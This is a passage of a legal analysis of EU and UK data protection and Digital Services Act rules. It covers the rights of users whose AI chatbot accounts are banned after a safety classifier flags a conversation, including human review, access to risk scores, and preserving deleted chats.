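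A provider could answer that Article 22 was not meant for trivial losses. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Someone who occasionally asks a free chatbot for recipes can switch to a competitor in minutes. A court might accept this argument for an account with little in it, especially if the suspension lasts only a few hours.

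A permanent ban can do more harm, even to a free user. The novelist could lose weeks of work on her plot, be unable to open another account with the same email address, and be left with a record linking her name to planning a poisoning. Google might also restrict a user's email. These effects are closer to the examples in the recital, though a court would probably want evidence of them in the particular case.

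A paid account used for work is the clearest case. A freelance programmer who relies on an AI agent to finish jobs for clients may lose income on the day of the ban, and she may have to rebuild her whole way of working to switch providers. If she contracts in her own name, she can rely on Article 22, but a company can't, because the GDPR protects individuals. If a provider suspends a whole firm over one employee's conversation, that employee can reasonably claim that the decision concerned her. Her colleagues would have more difficulty, since the provider did not evaluate anything they wrote.

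A draft from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, supports a broad reading of "decision" in Article 22. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the board discusses the systems that choose what users see on online platforms. It does not rule out that showing a user specific content could be a decision, particularly if it can have serious consequences. If the order of posts in a feed can qualify, it would be hard to argue that a permanent ban never can.

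### When a human reviewer makes a difference

Suppose a member of the provider's staff opens the novelist's case and sees a risk score of 0.93, the label "poisons" and a button to confirm the ban. The reviewer might notice from the login records that the account was stolen, but a reviewer who confirms the ban without seeing the conversation adopts the classifier's conclusion about what it meant.

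Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only a score may have the authority and competence but lacks the most relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered token human review in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers from the UK and Portugal. Uber had deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud after its software detected suspicious patterns. Uber said specialised staff in Kraków had investigated before it made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed about some of the deactivations, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made the staff's qualifications clear, and the drivers had not had a chance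 to speak to them before losing their accounts.

On the same day, the court ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company. It concerned drivers' access to information rather than deactivations. Ola assigned its drivers "fraud probability scores", which are very similar to an AI provider's risk score. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used these scores and drivers' earnings profiles in automated decisions, such as allocating rides.

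The Uber ruling is the closest precedent for a ban confirmed by someone who saw only a score. Uber had both detected the suspected violations and removed the accounts, and the court examined what its employees had actually contributed. But the ruling came from a national court, so judges in other EU countries do not have to follow it. The drivers had also lost their source of income, so the ruling is easier to apply to the freelance programmer than to someone with a free account.

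A provider might publish how often reviewers reject a flag to show that its review is meaningful, but this would help only if outsiders also knew what share of the classifier's flags were correct. In the earlier example, in which 1 in 1,000 accounts broke a rule, about half of the flags were wrong, so careful reviewers should reject about half of them. If they confirmed 99%, they would almost certainly not be checking, but that rate would be expected from careful reviewers if 99% of the flags were correct. The SCHUFA judgment does not help to set a threshold, because the German court had already found that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases.

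If a reviewer reads the full text before the ban, understands the policy, has enough time and is free to reject the flag, the decision is not solely automated. This holds even if the reviewer saw the score first and was influenced by it, or misjudged the novelist because she had deleted the chats that explained her plot. Article 22 applies to decisions made without human judgement and does not guarantee that the judgement is right, so the user would have to rely on other rights to challenge the mistake.

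The distinction is less clear when a ban depends partly on an old score. Suppose that nobody read the flagged conversation behind the novelist's 2026 warning. In 2030, a reviewer reads a second flagged conversation in full, finds a minor violation and bans her because it is her second. The provider could reasonably say that Article 22 does not apply, because a person read some of the evidence and made a decision. But if the second violation alone would have led only to a warning, the old score turned that warning into a ban. In SCHUFA, the court emphasised that the score played "a determining role" in granting credit. The old score could have played a similar role here, although the courts would have to extend the SCHUFA reasoning to reach that result.

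A user can rarely tell what the reviewer saw. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the company must be able to show that it follows the rules, and the Amsterdam court relied on what Uber had failed to show. A log entry that only reads "human review: yes" would be weak evidence. A better record would show what was on the reviewer's screen, how long they spent on the case, and whether they could have lifted the ban.

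### What it means to contest a ban

A solely automated ban is unlawful if no exception applies, and the user does not need to show that she was innocent. She needs the right to contest the ban when an exception does apply, because the provider can then rely on the exception only if it provides the required safeguards. Under the contract exception, a solely automated ban is lawful only if a person is available to reconsider it.

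An automated ban is still an automated decision if a human reviews it on appeal. That review is one of the safeguards that may make the decision lawful. If the provider deletes the conversation after the ban but before the appeal, the reviewer may have only the same 0.93 risk score and label to look at. In that case, the user has technically received human intervention, but the reviewer can do little more than repeat the classifier's conclusion.

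The weakest step in the user's argument is the last one, that contesting a ban requires something to examine. Article 22 does not mention evidence or require a company to keep the data behind a decision. The provider could also point out that the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. The novelist can still write to the company, explain that she is working on a thriller and send her manuscript. A reviewer could read her explanation and the manuscript and lift the ban.

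In many cases the user's explanation might be enough, because a provider willing to accept a plausible explanation can correct a mistake without the transcript. But if the provider rejects it, the only thing left to rely on is the score the user is disputing. The right to contest the decision would then let the user submit an objection, but not have it checked against any other evidence. EU courts generally interpret rights in a way that makes them work in practice, so the user has a good argument that "suitable measures" must include some way of checking whether the classifier was right.

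A court could accept that argument without creating a general right to a preserved transcript. It could hold that a provider may delete conversations whenever it likes, but can't maintain a solely automated ban once it can no longer reconsider the basis for the ban. The provider could then either keep the evidence while a user can still appeal or stop relying on the score when the evidence is gone. This seems the most natural reading of the safeguards, but no ruling discussed here decides the point. The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which may help the user learn what she has to rebut.

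A provider can't avoid these duties by offering the complaint procedure required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. That procedure has its own rule on human review of complaints. According to the European Data Protection Board, neither a complaint under the DSA nor a suspension under its rules on misuse affects a person's GDPR rights. The board also rejects the idea that the DSA, as the more specific law, overrides the GDPR, so a company covered by both has to comply with both. The board adopted this text for public consultation in September 2025, and the final wording could differ.

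A user who believes a company has breached Article 22 can complain to a data protection authority. If the authority rejects the complaint, as it did with OQ, the user can challenge that decision in court. The Court of Justice confirmed in SCHUFA that that court must fully review the authority's decision, not merely check whether it handled the complaint properly.

### The law in December 2026 and the changes under way

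The existing Article 22 still applies in the EU, but its wording may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its main aims include simplifying the GDPR and giving AI companies more freedom to use personal data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. It would have kept the three exceptions. But under the wording reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an automated decision could have been "necessary" for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A banned user could no longer have argued that automation was unnecessary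 simply because a person could have reviewed her case.

The proposal would have made automated bans easier to justify, but it would not have removed the user's safeguards. It replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, and the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision are in the third. A provider would still have had to handle appeals about conversations it had deleted.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have shared some of EDRi's concerns. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's first compromise text, which appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

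Barczentewicz (2026), who supports the reform, writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's later text of 21 May 2026 kept other parts of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" wording, and with it the prohibition recognised in SCHUFA. The clarification about contracts remained only in a recital, which could influence a court but would not bind it. The text also tasked the European Data Protection Board with specifying criteria for decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz considers this a mistake because he thinks the board already interprets the GDPR too strictly. It could help banned users, however, since the board could set out what a human reviewer must be able to see.

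The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Public summaries do not make clear whether the position kept the May wording of Article 22. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* both list the position's main GDPR changes without mentioning automated decisions.

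Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes that EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending packages of this kind by the end of 2026. Agreement on this package by then now looks unlikely.

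The Court of Justice may clarify Article 22 before legislators do. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring set for EU*, reports that an Austrian dispute between a consumer group and an online retailer over automated credit risk scoring is going to the court. Such scoring can determine which payment options a customer gets. If the court considers a retailer that uses scores in its own sales decisions, its ruling could help a banned AI user more than SCHUFA does. The ruling might also indicate how serious an effect must be for Article 22 to apply, since losing the option to pay later is a smaller setback than being refused a loan.

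The UK kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, but it has already replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They no longer prohibit solely automated decisions in general, so a company can make them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data. A company also can't automate a significant decision if it relies on the Act's new list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which includes preventing crime.

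Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which should weigh against finding meaningful involvement when a reviewer merely confirms a score. The government can make regulations about what meaningful involvement requires.

The UK safeguards apply to every significant decision that is solely automated, whatever legal ground the company uses. The company must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks for it. A novelist in the UK would therefore be less likely than one in the EU to show that her provider should not have automated the ban at all. She would have much the same right to a human review, and the same difficulty if the reviewer had only her explanation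 and the old score.

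## Using data rights to obtain the score and stop deletion

Article 22 protects the novelist only if no person really made the decision to ban her. Other GDPR rights cover any personal data a company holds about her, whoever made the decision. She can use them to get a copy of the score, to dispute it, and to stop the company from deleting her chats. Most of these rights are much more useful while the chats still exist.

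| GDPR provision | If the text exists | If only the score remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | She can get the flagged passage as well as the score | She can get the score, the label, the date and any logs |
| Accuracy (Article 5) | The company can check the score against the text | The company can show only that the classifier produced the score |
| Rectification (Article 16) | The company can reread the passage and withdraw the flag | She can have clerical errors corrected or add a statement |
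| Erasure (Article 17) | She can have a mistaken flag removed, but may lose evidence | She has an arguable case for removing the score |
| Restriction (Article 18) | She can stop the deletion of chats she needs | She can ask the company to stop using the score while it checks it |

### Asking for a copy

Under Article 15, the novelist can ask whether a company holds data about her, get a copy, and learn how it uses the data. According to *Right of access* (2025), a summary of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, she should receive the actual data, not just a summary of it. The first copy is free. The company has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex.

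A banned user doesn't have to give a reason for requesting her data. In its 2022 draft of the guidelines, the EDPB gives the example of a dismissed employee who wants evidence for a lawsuit, and concludes that the employer generally has to comply. A banned user can likewise request data to prepare an appeal.

In another example from the draft, which is very close to an account ban, a gaming platform restricts a player's account for cheating, and he asks for his data and the reasons. The EDPB thinks the platform should give him the information that led to the restriction, such as a log overview, the date and time, and any cheating software it detected, so that he can check that the information is accurate. The platform need not reveal how its anti-cheat software works if that is a trade secret. By analogy, the novelist should get the passage about toxins, its date, the score and the rule,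 but perhaps not the classifier's instructions.

The games industry groups ISFE-EGDF asked the board to clarify this example so that companies could fully protect their security. The final guidelines came out in 2023, and the list of main changes on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site, does not include the example. According to a footnote in the draft, a company may also sometimes be able to provide only basic information.

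The flagged sentence alone might not help the novelist much. Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* quotes a Court of Justice ruling that people can get extracts or even entire documents if they need them to exercise their rights effectively. She could argue that the ruling covers the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies.

An access request can also provide some details missing from the companies' published policies, such as how long OpenAI and Google keep text because of a violation. Article 15 requires a company to state how long it expects to keep the data, or how it decides that period.

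The company does not have to supply a conversation it has already deleted under its normal policy. Asking is still worthwhile because companies sometimes keep data for too long. The EDPB's draft describes an employer that receives an access request and finds an old job application it should have deleted. The employer has to provide a copy of the application before deleting it.

Google poses a different problem because it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. A company can refuse a request if it can't tell which data belong to the person asking. But Ropes & Gray's *European Data Protection Board Updates Data Subject Access Guidance* explains that the company should not refuse extra details that might help identify the data, such as the day and time of a video recording. The novelist could supply the date of her chat and a distinctive sentence from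 it, although Google might still be unable to link the chat to her.

A formal access request may produce more than a company's export tool, which Anthropic can limit for banned users. Under the GDPR, a company that withholds data from an access request has to explain why within a month, and it generally can't withhold everything just because part of it is sensitive. People keep this right after losing their accounts. The Luxembourg supervisory authority (2025) describes a company that suspended a customer's account in October 2019 over suspected fraud, then answered his access request that December by sending him an encrypted USB stick.

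### Whether a label and a number are enough of an explanation

For solely automated decisions, Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU.

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she might not be able to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more.

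In 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient, but the company provided nothing further. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the judges in Vienna found it odd that the score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her showed very good credit. They asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her and whether she was entitled to verify it.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the company used. An expert in Vienna had recommended that the disclosure include the mathematical formula, but the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different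 data would have changed the result.

"Poisons, 0.93" would probably fail this test because it gives the result without showing the novelist which conversation the company used or how the score led to a ban. A better explanation would identify her question about toxins, quote the rule and describe what happens when a score passes the threshold. It might add that the score would have been much lower if she had not asked whether a post-mortem would detect the toxin.

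That last sentence is the most useful to her, but once the company has deleted the text, it can write that sentence only if it has already tested how a different question would have scored. The test requires running the classifier on an altered version of the conversation. The company could do this at the time of the flag and keep the result. Otherwise, it can describe only its general procedure and the date of the conversation. The Court of Justice held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decision, but it did not consider a company that had deleted the data needed for the explanation.

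CK's case also shows why a user should ask for the score that the company actually used, with its date and the classifier version. The court held that CK could obtain the real credit profile and an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received.

The right to an explanation is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22. If a reviewer read the novelist's conversation before banning her, she could still request her data but might have no right to an explanation of the classifier's logic.

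### Whether a score can be inaccurate

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement. A provider might answer that a risk score is an opinion, which is not inaccurate just because the user disagrees with it.

The closest guidance comes from the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and challenged the result without success, then asked the examining body for all his personal data. It withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that scripts were not generally personal data. The court disagreed. It held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, so both his answers and the examiner's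 comments qualified. The case was about an older directive, but the GDPR defines personal data in much the same way.

A risk score is therefore personal data even if it is only an opinion. Correcting it is harder. The court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam is meant to reveal what a candidate knew on the day, so a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong answers afterwards. But the court gave three examples of real inaccuracy:

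- The examiners mix up the scripts and give a candidate someone else's answers. For a banned user, the equivalent is a score for a conversation that a thief had on her account.
- Some of the pages go missing. This resembles a record that contains the flagged question but not the rest of the conversation.
- The comments do not correctly record what the examiner thought. A provider would make the same error if its classifier produced 0.39 and its database stored 0.93.

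None of these examples covers an examiner who misunderstood a good answer and honestly recorded a low opinion of it. The novelist's main complaint is that the classifier made this kind of mistake. A provider could argue from *Nowak* that its score is accurate as long as it matches what the classifier produced.

She could reply that her data has a different purpose. The examiner's comments exist to record an evaluation, but a company keeps a risk score for years to act against people who break its rules. A score that treats a thriller as a murder plan is inaccurate for that purpose. This argument is reasonable, but *Nowak* does not settle it.

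Whether she can have the record corrected may depend largely on how the company words it. If the company stores "This user violated our policy on poisons", she has a strong case for correction, because that is a claim about what she did and it can be false. If it stores only "On 14 January 2026, our classifier scored this conversation 0.93 for poisons", the record is accurate even if the classifier was wrong, and she may have to settle for a note that she disputes the result and was writing a novel. Such a note would be of little use if the automated system that counts her violations ignored it.

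### Whether a company should erase a score it cannot check

Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs the data or has no lawful basis for using them. The company also has to be able to show that its data are accurate. Once it has deleted the conversation, it can't show that the novelist broke the rule, so she could argue that it should delete the score as well.

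*Nowak* gives her some support. The CJEU suggested that an examining body no longer needs a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments once nobody can challenge the result and both have "lost any probative value". The court treated the answers and comments as useful for the same length of time, whereas Anthropic's policy lets it keep the score for about five years after the text is deleted.

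The provider replies that the score accurately records a past assessment, and that its logs prove the assessment took place. Universities similarly keep marks long after they shred the exam papers. The provider also needs the score to recognise repeat violators.

The reply defends keeping a record more convincingly than it defends using that record against her. A university normally lets students challenge a mark before it destroys the papers, but the novelist may not learn that an old flag matters until she gets a second one years later. No ruling discussed here requires it, but a sensible compromise would let the company keep the score as a record of what its classifier did, without counting it as a proven violation once she disputes it and nobody can check it.

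Even if she could have the score erased, she should get a copy first, because she may need it to show a court why the company banned her. The company could also refuse to erase it, because Article 17 does not apply to data that are necessary for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims. That exception allows a company to keep evidence but does not require it to, so it would not help her save the chats she needs.

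### Why a restriction request should come first

Restriction under Article 18 is better suited to saving evidence. The company keeps the data but can do almost nothing else with it without the user's consent. The GDPR counts deletion as processing, so a restriction should prevent deletion too.

Suppose the novelist deletes the chats in which she planned her plot and is banned 25 days later. The next day, she sends an ordinary access request. Anthropic and OpenAI both normally remove deleted chats within 30 days.

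| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | She deletes her plot chats |
| 25 | 26 March | The company bans her account |
| 26 | 27 March | She asks for a copy of her data |
| 30 | 31 March | The company has normally removed the chats by now |
| 57 | 27 April | Its usual deadline for answering her request |
| 118 | 27 June | Its deadline if the request is complex |

A company that handled her request routinely could reply in late April that it no longer has the chats. It would probably still have the flagged question about toxins, but not the evidence that the question was research for a thriller.

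The EDPB has tried to prevent this. In the 2022 draft, it advised companies to answer before the data disappear if the retention period is shorter than the time they have to reply, and said they must not erase data to escape a request. The European Tech Alliance, an industry group, wanted the reference to retention periods removed, arguing that it went beyond the GDPR and ignored practical difficulties. According to Ropes & Gray, the final version clarifies that a company may keep data due for deletion in order to answer a request, but for no more than three months after receiving the request.

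An access request should therefore give the chats some protection, but the guidelines are not law, and three months may be too short for an appeal followed by a complaint. The novelist should ask for restriction in the same message as access, and put it first. Two of the grounds in Article 18(1) fit her case:

- Under point (a), she can contest the accuracy of data, and the company must restrict them for as long as it needs to check. This suits the score.
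- Under point (c), she can ask the company to keep data that it no longer needs but that she requires for a legal claim. This suits the plot chats, which the company is about to delete because it has no further use for them.

An internal appeal may not count as a legal claim, so she should say that she is also considering a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. She should list the chats as precisely as she can and give the date she deleted them.

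Point (a) might also stop the company from relying on the score while it checks. But a company can still use restricted data to protect other people's rights or for important public interests, and it would probably cite one of these grounds to keep the ban. If the company has only the score, it may never finish checking, and Article 18 does not specify what happens then.

The company also has up to a month to tell her what it has done about a restriction request. But it must act "without undue delay", and a company that knows the chats will disappear in four days could hardly justify waiting four weeks. A dated request would also show later that the company had known she needed the chats.

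No request can recover data the company has already erased. Thirty days is a maximum, so the chats might be gone by day 10. If she had deleted her chats six months before the ban, or used a Gemini chat that Google keeps for only 72 hours, there would be nothing left to restrict.

### When a company can refuse or withhold data

A company can refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026, the Court of Justice decided in Brillen Rottler that even a person's first request can be excessive. An Austrian man had signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician said public reports showed that he did this to many companies.

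According to the CJEU's press release, *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026), the company must demonstrate abusive intent by showing that the person wanted to create the conditions for a compensation claim, not to learn how the data was used and check whether that use was lawful. The ruling should rarely affect someone like the novelist, who wants to know why she lost her account. It could affect someone who opened accounts in order to get banned and then demand money.

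The ruling's section on compensation may matter more to her. People can claim for a breach of the right of access, but they must prove actual damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause of that damage. A provider would argue that the novelist lost her evidence because she deleted it. That argument would be much weaker if the provider had received her restriction request while it still had the chats.

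The law could become less favourable to users. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let a company refuse a request if it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might try to apply this to users who want evidence for an appeal. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor recommended keeping the current burden of proof and requiring companies to show abusive intent.

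Other people's data are a smaller obstacle. If the novelist's chats mention a friend's illness, she typed those details herself, so disclosing them to her would rarely do harm. Where there is a real conflict, the EDPB advises companies to consider redacting part of the material and not to withhold all of it. However, Ropes & Gray note that the right of access may not extend to the names of employees who looked at her data.

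Companies have a better reason to withhold details of how they detect violations. Someone who knew the threshold and the classifier's instructions could rewrite a forbidden request until it passed. Even disclosing which passage was flagged would give such a person a clue, but an innocent user can hardly defend herself without knowing which passage it was.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see. It rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would expose trade secrets. The EDPB's gaming example is older and seems to let the platform decide more of this itself. An authority could check whether the novelist's score passed the threshold without revealing the threshold to her.

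The remedies chapter of the GDPR (EUR-Lex, 2016) lets her complain to the data protection authority in the country where she lives, and go to court if the authority does not report on progress or the outcome within three months. She can also sue the company in her home courts. Three months is too long to wait when the chats will be deleted in four days, so if the company ignores her restriction request, she may need to ask a court for an urgent order to preserve them.

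## Whether the Digital Services Act entitles a banned chatbot user to reasons

Under the GDPR, the novelist has to ask for her data, and she can be sure of an explanation only if no person really made the decision to ban her. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) could give her more, because it requires companies to send a banned user a statement of reasons without waiting for a request, even if a person made the decision. But it applies only to "hosting services", and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is one when people use it for private conversations.

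### Which services have which duties

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find information. A company's duties depend on which type of service it provides:

| Type of service | What it does | Duties that matter for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores information that a user provides, at the user's request | Statement of reasons (Article 17) |
| Online platform | Hosts information and also disseminates it to the public at the user's request | The same, plus an internal appeal (Article 20), outside dispute settlement (Article 21) and rules on suspending people who misuse the service (Article 23) |
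| Online search engine | Lets users search, in principle, all websites | No statement of reasons, unless it also counts as a hosting service |
| Very large platform or search engine | Has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a designation from the European Commission | Assessing and reducing risks to society as a whole, in addition to the duties above that already apply |

A company that only transmits data or copies it temporarily has much lighter duties than a hosting service. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, gives the example of a content delivery network, which speeds up websites by keeping copies of them around the world. If the network scans its clients' material and restricts an account, it must have clear and fair rules, but it does not have to give the client reasons or hear an appeal. A chatbot that fell outside the hosting category would have no greater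 duties to a banned user.

Article 17 covers certain decisions by a hosting service, including suspending or terminating an account, but only if the service acted because the user provided information that was illegal or broke the service's terms. Unlike a ban for an unpaid bill, a ban over the novelist's question about toxins meets this condition, because she typed the question herself.

Husovec lists three cases in which the company does not have to give a statement of reasons: when the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam, when the restriction was ordered by an authority that must supply its own reasons, and when the company has no electronic contact details for the user. None of these would apply to the novelist.

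### How the parts of a chatbot fit the definitions

A service like ChatGPT combines several features, and each fits the definitions differently. The table largely follows *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), which argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform.

| Feature | Hosting service? | Online platform? | Search engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private chats | Disputed | No | Only when the chatbot searches the web |
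| Chats shared by link | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Published custom assistants | Yes | Usually | No |
| Web search | Disputed | No | Yes |

Custom assistants are the clearest case. A paying ChatGPT user can write instructions, upload files and publish the result as a "GPT" that any registered user can find and open. The user plainly asks OpenAI to store this material and make it public.

It is less clear whether shared chats are disseminated to the public. Anyone with the link can open one, but the DSA's recitals describe public dissemination as making information easily accessible to users in general. Lorente and Gardhouse think shared links don't meet this description because nobody can search for them or browse them within ChatGPT. The novelist could post her link on a popular forum, where thousands of people might see it, but then the forum would be disseminating the chat.

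Private chats can't make a chatbot an online platform, because normally only the user sees them. They could still make it a hosting service, and Article 17 applies to hosting services even if they aren't online platforms.

However, a ban affects the whole account, not just the feature that led to it. Suppose the novelist has also published an assistant that helps other writers find plot holes. When the company bans her over a private chat, she also loses her account on a service that clearly hosts her work. Article 17 applies when a provider terminates an account over information the user provided, and its wording does not require that information to have been public. She would therefore have a better claim to reasons than someone who used only private chats.

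The company could reply that each feature should be judged separately, and point to WhatsApp as an example. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) describes WhatsApp as a hybrid of private messaging and an online platform. Only its Channels feature, which people use to broadcast to large audiences, led to the designation. *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* (European Audiovisual Observatory) reports the Commission's clarification that WhatsApp's private messaging is outside the scope of the DSA. This supports dividing up a service, but it doesn't settle how to treat the private part of a chatbot, because an AI company receives the user's messages itself and keeps them for her to return to, while WhatsApp passes private messages from one person to another.

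### Whether storing private chats is hosting

The DSA defines hosting as "the storage of information provided by, and at the request of," a user. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that saved prompts meet this definition. The user writes the prompt, so she provides the information. She may never explicitly ask for it to be stored, but she expects to be able to find the conversation in her history, continue it later and share it. They also note that the recitals refer to a "direct request" for making information public but use no such strong language for storage, which suggests that an implied request to store something is enough.

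The way the companies handle saved chats supports this view. ChatGPT, for example, keeps them until the user deletes them, much as an online drive keeps documents. If the novelist uploads 200 pages of her manuscript and works on them with the chatbot for a month, it would be strange to deny that the company stored them at her request.

Lorente and Gardhouse also describe the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that people using a large generative model request information but hardly provide it, because the model writes the text. Hacker and colleagues also relied on a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' posts. A company that writes the replies itself is even more involved than one that promotes other people's posts.

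The first point is stronger for the model's replies than for the user's prompts. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's output does not count as hosted information, but the novelist lost her account over a prompt she wrote herself.

Neutrality matters for "safe harbour", the rule that generally protects hosts from liability for what their users upload. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its output was other people's content, which might have given OpenAI this protection. A court might therefore hesitate to call a chatbot a host. But Husovec stresses that a provider that loses safe harbour must still follow the DSA's procedures for moderating content. So a court could hold an AI company liable for its model's output and still require it to explain why it banned a user over what they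 wrote.

A better objection to calling a chatbot a hosting service is that storage is incidental. People use a chatbot to get an answer, and most online services keep some of what their users type. If keeping it were enough, a translation website that saved recent searches would be a hosting service too. The objection is particularly strong for temporary chats, since a user who turns off her history has asked the company not to store the conversation for her, and any copy it keeps for safety reasons is for its own purposes.

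Some writers have doubted that the DSA covers generative AI at all. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites a 2023 post on an Oxford law blog that described the Act's failure to apply directly to generative AI developers as a loophole that urgently needed fixing. ChatGPT has since added a search feature and a public directory of custom assistants, which make it harder to argue that the whole service is exempt.

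The argument that saved chats are hosted seems the stronger one, but none of the rulings discussed here settles the question. If saved chats are hosted, the novelist should still have a right to reasons after a chat is deleted. Whether Article 17 applies depends on the kind of service and the ground for the ban, and the company does not have to be still storing the text for her when it bans her.

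### What the companies and the Commission have said

The AI companies accept that the DSA covers part of what they do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that "some aspects" of Claude.ai are within its scope but doesn't list them. It mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search provider and taking action against accounts, so web search is probably one of them. A banned Claude user can't tell from the overview whether Anthropic thinks it owes her reasons for a ban over a private chat.

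OpenAI describes its services more broadly in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers the ordinary ChatGPT chat interface as well as web search, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI also writes there that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. That article binds only online platforms, so OpenAI appears to accept that at least one of these services is a platform. But "certain" could refer only to decisions about GPTs and forum posts. OpenAI's report for 2024 expressly included accounts terminated for content that broke the law or OpenAI's policies.

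A user could cite these reports against the company, but they are not an admission that it owes her a statement of reasons. Some DSA reporting duties apply to intermediary services that don't host anything, and a company may report more than it has to.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, calling it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). OpenAI did not contest the description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold for designation.

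The designation does not by itself give a banned user a right to reasons. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo annual audits, give vetted researchers access to data, publish a repository of advertisements and report on its moderation twice a year. It will also have to offer users the option of recommendations that aren't based on profiling, but none of these duties requires it to explain an individual ban.

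Being a search engine does not make ChatGPT a hosting service either. The DSA does not say which kind of intermediary a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store people's queries to improve and personalise results, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) makes a similar argument about chatbots. Husovec leaves the question open. In his example, a search engine removes a news site from its results. If search engines counted as hosts with respect to their links, the site would be the most obvious beneficiary, because the search engine would owe it reasons. The person searching would still need to show that the company was hosting her queries.

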